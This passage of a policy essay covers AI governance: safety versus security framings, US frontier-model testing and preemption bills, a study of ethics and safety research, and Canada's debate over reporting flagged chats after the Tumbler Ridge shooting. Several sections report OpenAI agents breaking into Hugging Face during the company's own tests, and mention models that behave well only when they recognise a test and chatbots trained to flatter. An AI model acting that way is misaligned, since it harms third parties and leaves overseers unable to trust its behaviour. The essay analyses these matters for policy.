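"Security" is also ambiguous. To an engineer, AI security usually means protecting a model from attackers, such as a spy who wants to steal its weights. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the word this way when it describes American policy as moving away from safety, and it gives alignment as an example of safety. The British government mainly means protecting the country from people who misuse AI, such as a terrorist who asks a model for help with a nerve agent.

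In both senses, security is protection against an enemy. The presence of an enemy explains the pattern in the table better than the size of the harm does. Child sexual abuse is a present harm to individuals, yet it stayed in the British institute's remit because a criminal commits it. A hiring tool that marks down women and a chatbot that flatters a lonely teenager have no attacker behind them. The security framing therefore differs from both the platform-harm and catastrophic-risk framings. An ordinary fraud is a security matter in Britain, but it would be far too small for California's SB 53.

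MacCarthy makes a good case for the new name. He argues that politicians adopted "AI safety" because it was vague enough to cover real dangers, such as weapons and hacking, while placating people who feared extinction. The word then made the institutes look preoccupied with extinction, though they tested for other things. He didn't want them to stop working on bias, which he thinks developers have to address in the model itself rather than leave to the businesses that use it.

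The renaming is also relevant to the fear that anger about content moderation might spill over to work on bioweapons. Lutnick did connect the old institute with censorship. But the work on bioweapons survived under a narrower label, much as supporters of a narrow definition of safety would have hoped, while the work on bias did not survive.

Loss of control is the hardest case, because the danger comes from the system itself and there may be no human enemy. Kyle acknowledged this in his letter, writing that risks might come not only from people misusing models but "from the models themselves", and that the government must not ignore them. CAISI's task list has no equivalent. The closest item is "covert, malicious behavior" in rivals' systems, which would not cover an American model that deceived its American developer. The limit to "demonstrable risks" is also an obstacle, because people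 worried about losing control want governments to look for the danger before anyone has demonstrated it.

Kapoor and Narayanan recommend treating the model as a possible intruder and concentrating on control. This leaves out most of alignment, because control can restrict what a model does without changing its goals.

MacCarthy called fears about AI escaping control "far-fetched" 17 months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An institute that studied only criminals and hostile states would not have looked for an attack that no one had ordered.

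### Mythos and the return of government testing

The Trump administration spent its first year opposing AI rules, and in December 2025 the president ordered a campaign against state AI laws. In April 2026, Anthropic released its new model, Mythos, to only a limited group of users. The model could reportedly find thousands of weaknesses in major operating systems by itself. According to *The End of the AI Binary* (Frazier, 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and a new OpenAI model and found that an unskilled attacker could use them for extensive cyberattacks.

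Within weeks Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested that AI models might need an approval process like the one for new drugs. On 5 May CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios used the word "safety" in its headline, while NIST used "security" in the title of *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

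On 2 June Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that set up the federal testing scheme. It works in three steps:

1. Officials measure a model's hacking ability with classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
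3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as power companies can strengthen their defences before everyone has the model.

The order rules out a mandatory licence, but events that month made the scheme look less voluntary. On 12 June the government barred non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, the version Anthropic had released to the public. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban "chaotic". According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed two weeks later that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to users the government had vetted. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the scheme as voluntary "in name only". The order doesn't force any company to take part, but one that had seen the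 government cut off a rival's foreign customers would have a strong reason to cooperate.

Outsiders can't judge the scheme properly because the White House did not publish the detailed rules it completed in August. The rules were still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what was unclear, including which models the scheme covers. People briefed on the rules told Axios that a covered model has "state-of-the-art" capabilities and poses national security risks (*Scoop*, 4 August 2026), but the rules define neither term clearly.

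They also exclude open models, which anyone can download. This is hard to justify on security grounds, because nobody can recall an open model after its release, so checking it beforehand matters more.

The June order has another gap, because it covers models based only on their hacking ability. The government would designate a model that is excellent at finding software flaws but little help with biology, and would not designate one that is mediocre at hacking but can guide a beginner through making a pathogen. The August rules may be broader, since a pathogen is a national security risk, and CAISI's agreements could also cover biology. But both the rules and the agreements depend on the developer's cooperation.

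The scheme is weakest on loss of control. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. The agents attacked Hugging Face during a company's own tests, so a review just before release could have come too late. The order also directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but nobody at OpenAI had set out to break into Hugging Face. The White House completed its rules weeks after the attack, but they include no system for publicly reporting such incidents, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September.

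Mythos changed federal policy more than years of argument about extinction or bias had. The danger it revealed was familiar to officials because governments have long defended their networks against hackers. Frazier, who supports rapid adoption of AI, concluded that Congress should pass a law requiring reviews of the most capable models, with an expiry date so that the law does not outlast the threats it was written for.

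### China's single word

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so Chinese officials do not have to choose between the two. It appears in the Chinese titles of the country's Food Safety Law and its Cybersecurity Law.

Chinese policy on AI is similarly broad. In September 2025 the national standards committee for cybersecurity issued the second version of its framework for governing AI risks. It covers discrimination, leaks of personal data, emotional dependence on human-like chatbots, help with weapons of mass destruction, and the possibility of AI escaping human control. In Britain and America, those subjects are now spread across several agencies or missing. But the framework is only guidance, so companies can't be fined for ignoring it.

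In December 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, proposed binding rules for chatbots that imitate people. Under the draft, a provider would have to watch for signs of emotional dependence, and a human employee would have to take over the conversation if a user spoke explicitly of suicide. The provider would also have to remind users of any age to take a break after two hours of continuous use, while California's SB 243 requires such reminders only for known minors.

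The same draft would ban chatbots from producing content that endangers national security or harms the nation's honour. A Chinese regulator can therefore use one word for protecting a suicidal user and for suppressing political criticism. Lutnick's complaint about censorship in the name of security fits these rules much better than the American institute, which had no power to censor anyone. The dangers covered by the shared word also have unequal weight in law. The draft sets detailed duties on content and emotional dependence, but leaves loss of control to the guidance.

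## Which rules would a US federal law keep, and which would it override?

While the White House was setting up voluntary tests for frontier models, members of Congress were arguing about which state AI laws to keep. Most federal proposals since late 2025 would keep laws that protect children from chatbots but override those on catastrophic risk, such as California's SB 53, so a state law's chance of surviving now depends on which kind of safety it covers.

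### Minimums and maximums

Congress can override state law, which lawyers call preemption. How much a state loses depends on whether Congress sets a minimum or a maximum. Suppose a federal law required chatbots to remind children to take a break every four hours. California's SB 243 requires a reminder every three hours. If the federal rule is a minimum, or "floor", companies in California must still follow the stricter state rule. If it is a maximum, or "ceiling", California can't require reminders more often than every four hours.

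The federal minimum wage is a floor, so states can require employers to pay more, and many do. Federal nutrition label rules are a ceiling, because a state can't make food companies print a different label. Congress can also bar states from regulating something without setting any rule of its own.

A ceiling can still protect people well if Congress sets it high enough. SB 53 gives nobody the power to stop a dangerous model, so Californians might be safer under a federal law that gave someone that power, even if it overrode SB 53. But they would depend on Congress to update the law as the technology changed.

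### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. LawAI, a legal research institute, says the moratorium would have replaced those laws with "essentially nothing". The moratorium would have blocked AI-specific rules on both kinds of safety, including rules on suicidal teenagers and on bioweapons. States could still have enforced laws that apply to everyone, such as those against fraud.

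Concern about children helped defeat the moratorium in the Senate. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had worked for years on a bill to protect children online, negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main supporter there. The compromise would have shortened it to five years and exempted child-safety laws. But an exempted law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and child-safety groups feared that companies would use this condition to attack every such law. Blackburn soon withdrew her support, arguing that Congress should pass its own protections before blocking the states'. On 1 July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

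They agreed less than the margin suggests. Once the compromise had collapsed, the moratorium was going to lose, so its supporters had little reason to vote for it, and some opponents cared more about states' rights than about children. Even so, supporters of preemption had learned that they needed to address child safety.

They tried again that autumn, when Trump wanted Congress to block state AI laws through the annual defence bill. Some Republicans sought a compromise that would let states protect children or prevent fraud, but the party dropped the block from the bill, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

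### The order of December 2025

Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on 11 December 2025. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. He also told officials to look for ways to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous.

Section 8 told officials to draft a proposal for Congress to preempt state AI laws that conflicted with the administration's policy. The proposal had to leave in place lawful state rules on child safety, data centres and state governments' own use of AI.

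This exemption covered only some of the concerns in the platform-harm framing. It protected a law that keeps a chatbot from encouraging a teenager's suicide, but not a law that keeps hiring software from unfairly rejecting women. Elsewhere in the order, Trump singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination for criticism. The exemption also left out catastrophic-risk laws. Even child-safety laws got limited protection, because Section 8 restricted what officials could propose to Congress but did not restrict which laws the task force could challenge.

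In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress adopt federal protections for children and bar states from regulating AI development, which the administration considered a national matter. SB 53 regulates developers, so it would probably not have survived. States could still have enforced generally applicable laws, including those that protect children. SB 243 applies specifically to chatbots, so it seemed less likely to survive under this wording than under Section 8.

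### The draft of June 2026

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, which it defines with the same thresholds as SB 53. Violations could cost them up to $1 million a day. In return, the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI.

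The draft would also have written CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, into law. It would have required audits of the leading laboratories twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards. Roll Call points out that the draft did not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the wording could preempt all three state laws.

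The draft covered more than catastrophic risk. Trahan's office said it would have overridden a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on marking AI-generated content. People may want to see those summaries because they suspect a company of using their work or personal information, a concern unrelated to catastrophic risk.

Separating development from use does not separate catastrophic risks from platform harms. For example, a chatbot might flatter its users because its developer rewarded it for their approval during training. A state law against that training method would regulate development, so the draft would have blocked it. A state law against selling flattering chatbots to teenagers would have been more likely to survive, though both laws would address the same flaw.

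Consumer advocates, labour unions and House Democrats objected to the draft within days. Groups concerned with catastrophic risk also objected, even though the draft addressed it. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that preempting state laws would be a "generational mistake", because the draft turned the existing minimum requirements into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the attention to loss of control but said that a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". He noted that states already did far more to protect children and consumers than the draft would.

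LawAI also thought Congress should not pass the draft as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan made changes in that direction. On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act with two other Republicans and two other Democrats, and the House referred it to two committees (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026). The bill deals only with catastrophic risk, and it goes considerably further than any of the three state laws (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

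It sets up three levels of duties. Every developer of a frontier model must report critical safety incidents and publish a report on each new model. A large developer must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for a yearly independent audit. To count as large, a company must have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million. This definition covers some well-funded laboratories whose sales are too low to meet SB 53's revenue test, but it still excludes any with no revenue.

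The top level covers developers that have spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion over three years. They must hire a government-licensed organisation to judge whether they have reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

A new Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a company could no longer comply just by keeping weak promises, as it can under SB 53.

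The bill's definition of catastrophic risk is close to SB 53's and keeps the words "single incident", so hundreds of separate suicides would still not count. But it adds cyber weapons to the weapons that a model must not help someone make. It could therefore cover a case that SB 53 probably doesn't, in which a criminal builds attack software with a model's help and directs every step himself.

The bill also lists "loss of control" of a model as a reportable incident, whether or not anyone is hurt. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had a harder time arguing that it didn't have to report something like the break-in at Hugging Face, though the bill doesn't define loss of control.

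The proposed law's most important new power would go to the secretary of commerce, who could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if only the developer's own staff were using it. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after making a new finding. The maximum penalty for disobeying an order would be $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

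The bill's procedure would also be the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. In June 2026, the administration abruptly barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models. Under the bill, an administration that justified such a ban by citing imminent catastrophic risk would have to give its reasons in writing and be ready to defend a final order in court.

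The weakest part of the bill is its standard of acceptable risk, which a developer meets if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths is

0.001 × 10,000 = 10 a year.

If a regulator values preventing a death at $13 million, roughly the figure US agencies use, the expected loss is $130 million a year. A popular model could easily be worth more than that to its users, in which case it would pass. A nuclear regulator would probably not accept the same odds from a power station. The definition doesn't require this calculation, but an assessor applying the definition would have no obvious reason to reject it.

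### What the FRONTIER Act would override

The bill would stop states from placing new frontier-model duties on AI developers in disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the bill's targets.

States could still enforce laws that protect minors from AI, laws on how businesses and individuals use it, and general laws that don't single out AI developers. California could still enforce Adam's Law (its newer law on children and chatbots) and the public nuisance and unfair competition laws its attorney general used to sue OpenAI over the break-in.

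Public Knowledge, a consumer group that opposed the June draft, now supports the bill. Rep. Lori Trahan's office attributes the change to the narrower preemption, which leaves child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing to the states. Overriding state laws on the same subject as the federal rules is easier to defend than the moratorium, which included no federal rules to replace the state laws.

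The FRONTIER Act's timing could still cause trouble. Large developers would have a year after it became law to publish their frameworks, but its section on state laws has no starting date of its own, so states might lose their rules months before the federal ones applied. One supporter quoted by Capitol Releases asked Congress to keep the state laws in force until the replacements are ready. The Act's preemption also has no end date, whereas the June draft's would have expired after three years.

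The word "new" is also open to dispute. The bill bars states from enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations", and SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The bill's sponsors clearly mean to override SB 53, but a state could argue that the law's duties are no longer new.

The clause on incident reports may also override more state rules than its sponsors intended. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", including the failure of a safety measure. Suppose a state required OpenAI to report every case in which ChatGPT's safeguards failed during a conversation with a suicidal adult. OpenAI could argue that the bill overrides this rule, because it develops the model as well as offering the chatbot. The state would answer that the rule concerns deployment, and that the clause's heading refers only to frontier AI. The rule would be much less likely to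 be overridden if it covered only children.

### The Senate talks

In September, Senators Cruz, John Thune (the Republican majority leader) and Amy Klobuchar (a Minnesota Democrat) were negotiating a different bill. They had not published any text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on two Senate aides and two other people familiar with the talks.

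The bill would have imposed a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could have challenged its decisions in court. The bill would also have overridden state AI laws.

California's legislators had dropped a duty of care from Adam's Law, where it would have protected children from chatbots. The idea came up again in Senate talks, this time as protection against mass casualties. Cruz said the talks concerned biological and nuclear threats. He had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child-safety legislation, so the two subjects were also competing for his committee's time.

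Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the senators disagreed about how far the bill should go and who should test the models. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce anything before the election.

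The table compares the proposals up to that point.

| Proposal | Federal rules | State catastrophic-risk laws | State laws on children and chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium passed by the House, May 2025 | Almost none | Blocked for ten years | Blocked for ten years |
| Proposal ordered by Trump, December 2025 | Left to the officials drafting it | Not protected | Kept |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Frameworks and audits | Overridden for three years | Mostly kept, as rules on use |
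| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Minimum standards, audits and emergency orders | Overridden with no end date | Kept |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Duty of care and power to block releases | Overridden | Unclear without a text |

### Federal bills on children and chatbots

An exemption in a bill on catastrophic risk gives children no new federal protection, but members of Congress have introduced separate bills that would. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and make chatbot companies verify users' ages. Senator Jon Husted's CHAT Act would require a parent's consent before a minor used a companion chatbot. In the House, the SAFE Bots Act would make chatbots tell minors that they are talking to a machine, give them information about crisis services and advise them to take breaks, much as SB 243 does.

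None of these bills had become law by the November elections. A bill that would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue the people who make or spread them got further, passing the Senate on 13 January 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

Federal child-safety bills can override state laws too. The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, which mainly concerns social media, would let states give minors stronger protections. A House version from December 2025 would have overridden state laws relating to the same subjects. If Congress used the House's approach for chatbots, a weaker federal child-safety law could override Adam's Law even if the FRONTIER Act left it in place.

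### Who objects, and to what

On 16 September ARI (2026) and a broad group of other organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders. Common Sense Media and Consumer Reports signed, as did the Future of Life Institute and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. They asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. They wrote that Congress should not trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

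The two camps are allies on preemption. Their letter prioritizes catastrophic risk and mentions chatbot rules for children only among other measures that deserve attention. Public Knowledge signed the letter while also supporting the FRONTIER Act, which would set a ceiling on catastrophic-risk rules that states could not exceed. These positions are compatible, because a group can prefer a federal floor, which states may exceed, and still accept a high ceiling as a compromise.

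Anthropic circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers, and Politico published a leaked copy in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might even make keeping a dangerous model off the market legally harder than it is now. Anthropic has spent heavily to elect candidates who favour AI safety rules, so the draft is some evidence that the company prefers rules that would cost it less.

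Advocates of light regulation object to the federal duties more than to the loss of state laws. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants a law that deals with people's main concerns without sacrificing innovation. The usual argument for overriding state laws is that companies can't efficiently follow dozens of different ones.

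That argument fits the current proposals badly. The three states' frontier laws are nearly identical, while chatbot laws vary much more. If the main concern were the cost of complying with different laws, Congress would have more reason to override the chatbot laws, but most of the proposals protect them.

A better argument for handling catastrophic risk nationally is that a pathogen made with a model's help would spread beyond the developer's home state. The federal government also has classified information and weapons experts that California lacks. Both points support a strong federal law, but they justify barring states from adding to it only if the additions would interfere with it.

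### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Any bill that the old Congress has not passed by then will lapse, including the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors would have to reintroduce.

Some members of Congress have already moved towards a federal floor, a minimum standard that states can exceed. Trahan has proposed revisions that would let stronger state laws stand. On 19 November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of a SAFE AI Act that would also preserve those laws (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

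If a federal law sets a floor, leaving stronger state laws in place, someone has to decide which state laws are stronger. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. If a federal law allowed 15 days but covered many more kinds of incident, New York's law would have the stricter deadline but cover fewer kinds of incident. Congress could avoid much of the litigation over which law is stronger by letting states add any duty that a company can meet while also obeying federal law.

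The new majority can't pass such a law alone. Trump can veto it, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of the votes in each house, which is 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Londoño expects the new Congress to want heavier rules than the administration will accept, and sees this as an opening for a lighter law. But Trump also needs Congress, since he can't preempt state laws by executive order. He might sign stronger federal rules on catastrophic risk in exchange for overriding the state laws, and Democrats would then have to decide whether the federal rules were worth giving up SB 53. If the two sides can't agree, the state laws will stay in force unless courts strike them down, and New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January.

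## Can one set of rules serve both aims?

Most of the bills in Congress deal with either catastrophic risk or harm to users, and the researchers who study these subjects seldom discuss each other's work. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) measured this divide in 3,555 papers available by July 2025. Half were AI ethics papers from that field's two main conferences. AI safety has no equivalent conference, so the safety papers came from an existing collection of peer-reviewed work and from the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

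### How rarely the two fields meet

GPT-6 Luna, a language model, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement and integration. Engagement measures how directly a paper addresses the other field. A paper gets 1 if it never mentions that field, 2 if it cites it in passing, and 4 if it is mainly about the relation between the fields. Integration measures how far a paper combines the concerns of both fields. A paper gets 3 if it argues that one problem is both an ethical and a safety problem, and 4 if it proposes a joint method or policy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted scores below 3 as low and sorted the papers into four "modes of engagement" by whether each score was high or low. They excluded 19 papers whose full text they could not get.

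| Mode | Engagement | Integration | What such a paper does | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | Keeps to its own field | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | Puts both sets of concerns side by side without discussing where they clash | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | Faces the disagreements and looks for joint work | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | Rejects the other field's way of seeing the problem | 32 |

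Ethics papers make up 26 of the 32 papers that confront the other field, and some of them argue that talk of future threats hides harm AI already does. Safety papers make up 38 of the 59 that connect the two fields.

Most of the 95.4% is probably due to ordinary specialisation rather than mutual hostility. A paper on bias in loan decisions gets low scores if it never mentions bioweapons, even though its author had no reason to mention them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but the scores don't measure whether an omission was deliberate.

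Using a model as judge adds some uncertainty. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh themselves checked all 172 papers that the model had first placed in the three rare modes, plus 100 of the others chosen at random. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with the model was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where they differed, they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores if convinced. This raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62, but these higher figures partly measure how convincing the model's reasons were. The random sample is also so small that even if the model was right about all 100 papers, it could have misplaced up to about 3% of the papers it called disengaged, or roughly 100. The fields would still be far apart, but there could be many more than 163 exceptions.

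The study found that researchers in both fields complain about many of the same problems: benchmarks don't measure what they claim to, nobody can properly explain a model's output, and companies reveal too little about their training data. But they want these problems solved for different purposes. An ethics researcher may want an explanation that a rejected loan applicant can use in an appeal, while a safety researcher wants to know whether a model is hiding something from its developer.

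This research helps lawmakers less than it could. Among the papers that connect safety and ethics, 13 of the 38 safety papers and only one of the 21 ethics papers discuss public oversight with real powers, including audits and incident reports.

### Five tools and what they would need

Incident reporting already exists for both kinds of harm. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, and SB 243 will require chatbot operators to count how often they refer users to crisis services. For SB 53's reports to reveal much about deaths linked to chatbots, legislators would have to extend the duty to companies that run chatbots on someone else's model, and allow separate deaths to be counted together. Because some users would die by suicide without any chatbot, a better trigger for a report than a death would be a conversation in which the chatbot discussed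 suicide methods, or a jump in crisis referrals after an update. SB 243 has the opposite gap, because a count of crisis referrals would not show that an AI agent had broken out of a test. To close that gap, the law would have to require reports of near misses that hurt nobody.

*Independent evaluation* is harder to share. Illinois will require audits of large frontier developers, and California's Adam's Law will require audits of chatbot operators. Both laws could use the same rules on auditor independence, but the work is different. An auditor of a companion chatbot needs months of usage records, because each reply may look harmless by itself. An evaluator of a frontier model needs access before release and some way to tell whether the model is behaving well only because it has recognised a test. A law could grant both kinds of access, though a firm good at one job may be bad at the other.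 Research could serve both aims. Of the 163 papers in the rare modes, about three quarters on each side deal with whether safety claims rest on good evidence, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the largest opportunity for cooperation is a joint account of what tests can prove.

SB 53's special *whistleblower protections* cover only certain risk staff, and only if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law itself. Product designers and the reviewers who read flagged conversations are the most likely to notice harm to users, so a broader law would have to include them and accept warnings about smaller dangers. It would also need a rule about evidence, because a reviewer who gives a user's conversation to a journalist exposes the user as well as the company.

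Legislators can word a *duty of care* almost identically for either harm, as the Senate talks on catastrophic risk and the early drafts of Adam's Law suggest, but its scope would have to change. To cover catastrophic risk, they would have to extend a duty written for children who use chatbots to people who never used the product, and to models that only the developer's staff use. If they started with a duty for frontier developers, they would have to add small companies that rent a model and give it a personality. Judges would still have to decide what care is reasonable. They can compare one chatbot's design with its competitors', but there is much less established practice for containing agents.

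*Liability* works best when the defendant can pay. Suppose a developer has $10 billion to lose, and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion,

but the most the developer can expect to pay is

0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million.

The threat of lawsuits therefore gives the company a reason to spend only up to $10 million on prevention, when $1 billion would be worth spending. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, and so would large penalties for near misses, which a company can pay because the disaster hasn't happened. In chatbot cases, by contrast, a large developer can usually afford the damages, but the family has difficulty proving what caused the death. The family needs access to the conversations and perhaps a lighter burden of proof.

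### The account that OpenAI banned

Applying more tools to more harms doesn't help when one protection weakens another. Canada has spent most of 2026 on such a case.

On 10 February an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in the town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). About 25 others were injured. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June without telling the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

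OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision not to notify the police in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers had considered referring it to the police but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that the company required. Some employees had disagreed and urged the company's leaders to notify the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Engadget's *Canadian government demands safety changes from OpenAI*.

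O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because someone planning violence may never mention the target, means and timing to a chatbot. Under the new criteria, it would refer the account. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon wanted more and asked the company to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to pass it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).

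In June the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34. According to the law firm Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), it would be among the first Canadian laws to put direct safety duties on chatbot companies. If a user expressed an intention to hurt others, the company would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a service with human staff. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* adds that a new Digital Safety Commission would issue guidelines on when to notify the RCMP. Companies would not have to search proactively for all harmful content.

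The bill excludes private messaging to preserve privacy. It would therefore cover a threat typed to ChatGPT but not the same threat typed to a friend, though the writer may think of both as private. The distinction is defensible because, with ChatGPT, the company's own product is answering.

### What to store, read and report

Suppose a company's software flags a private chat in which a user describes shooting people at a school. Under the platform-harm framing, the company has two separate responsibilities, to protect privacy and to protect users.

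| | If privacy comes first | If protecting users comes first | If catastrophic risk comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store | Only the flagged passage, for a short time | The whole conversation, so that families and courts can see it later | Chats about weapons of mass destruction or hacking, with links between accounts that may belong to one plan |
| Read | A person reads only what the software flagged | Trained staff read enough to judge the user's state of mind | Weapons and security specialists read across many accounts |
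| Report | A specific, imminent threat; otherwise only on a judge's order | A crisis service or parent, and the police if someone is in danger | Government specialists, even when there is no named target |

The rules in the last column would have done little about the Tumbler Ridge shooting. It killed or injured about 33 people, too few to meet SB 53's casualty threshold, and nothing suggests that it came near the law's alternative threshold of $1 billion in property damage. Even a larger shooting would probably not have qualified, because a person carried it out with guns. A company that watched only for catastrophes could have ignored the account, and SB 53's special whistleblower rules would probably not have protected an employee who reported it to California's attorney general.

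Privacy and the protection of users conflict more directly, and the reason is partly arithmetic. Take a chatbot with 100 million users, of whom 10 will commit a serious attack this year. The software flags 9 of the 10, and wrongly flags just 1 in 10,000 of everyone else:

100,000,000 × 0.0001 = 10,000 harmless people.

Fewer than one flagged user in a thousand is dangerous. If human reviewers clear 99% of the harmless users and miss one attacker, the police receive 108 names, 8 of them attackers. Many people would accept a hundred unnecessary police visits to prevent eight attacks. If the reviewers were more cautious and cleared only 90%, the police would make a thousand unnecessary visits, some to novelists and teenagers making bad jokes.

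These numbers are invented, and only the companies can supply real ones. A law could require each company to publish how many chats it flags, how many its staff read, how many it refers to the police, and how many referrals turn out to be justified. Publishing these totals would not expose any user, and it would help both a privacy regulator and anyone who thinks the company reports too little.

Bill C-34 goes part of the way by requiring companies to tell the commission any criteria they have for passing chats to the RCMP. The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* warns that companies will see this as encouragement to report more, and that the police may then get private conversations they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain. The worry is reasonable. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists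 protection against unreasonable search among the rights that the bill engages. Heavy reporting could also backfire if troubled users stopped confiding in a chatbot that might have referred them to a crisis service.

A sensible approach would be for the company first to interrupt the chat and offer human help immediately, then have trained staff read the context, and call the police without a warrant only when lives seem to be in danger. It could keep the flagged conversation under seal for a fixed period so that investigators could ask a judge for it later. OpenAI's flexible criteria suit this approach better than its old ones because they don't require a user to spell out a plan.

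### Names, ages and secrets

Once the Tumbler Ridge shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account. A ban does little if the banned person can sign up again, and O'Leary promised better detection of repeat offenders. Checking everyone's identity would be the surest method, but then a woman asking how to leave a violent husband would also have to give her name. People who worry about catastrophe face the same choice when someone loses access for asking about pathogens. They could settle for checking the identity of users who want advanced help with biology or hacking and leaving ordinary chat anonymous, but that would not have stopped the shooter from opening her second account.

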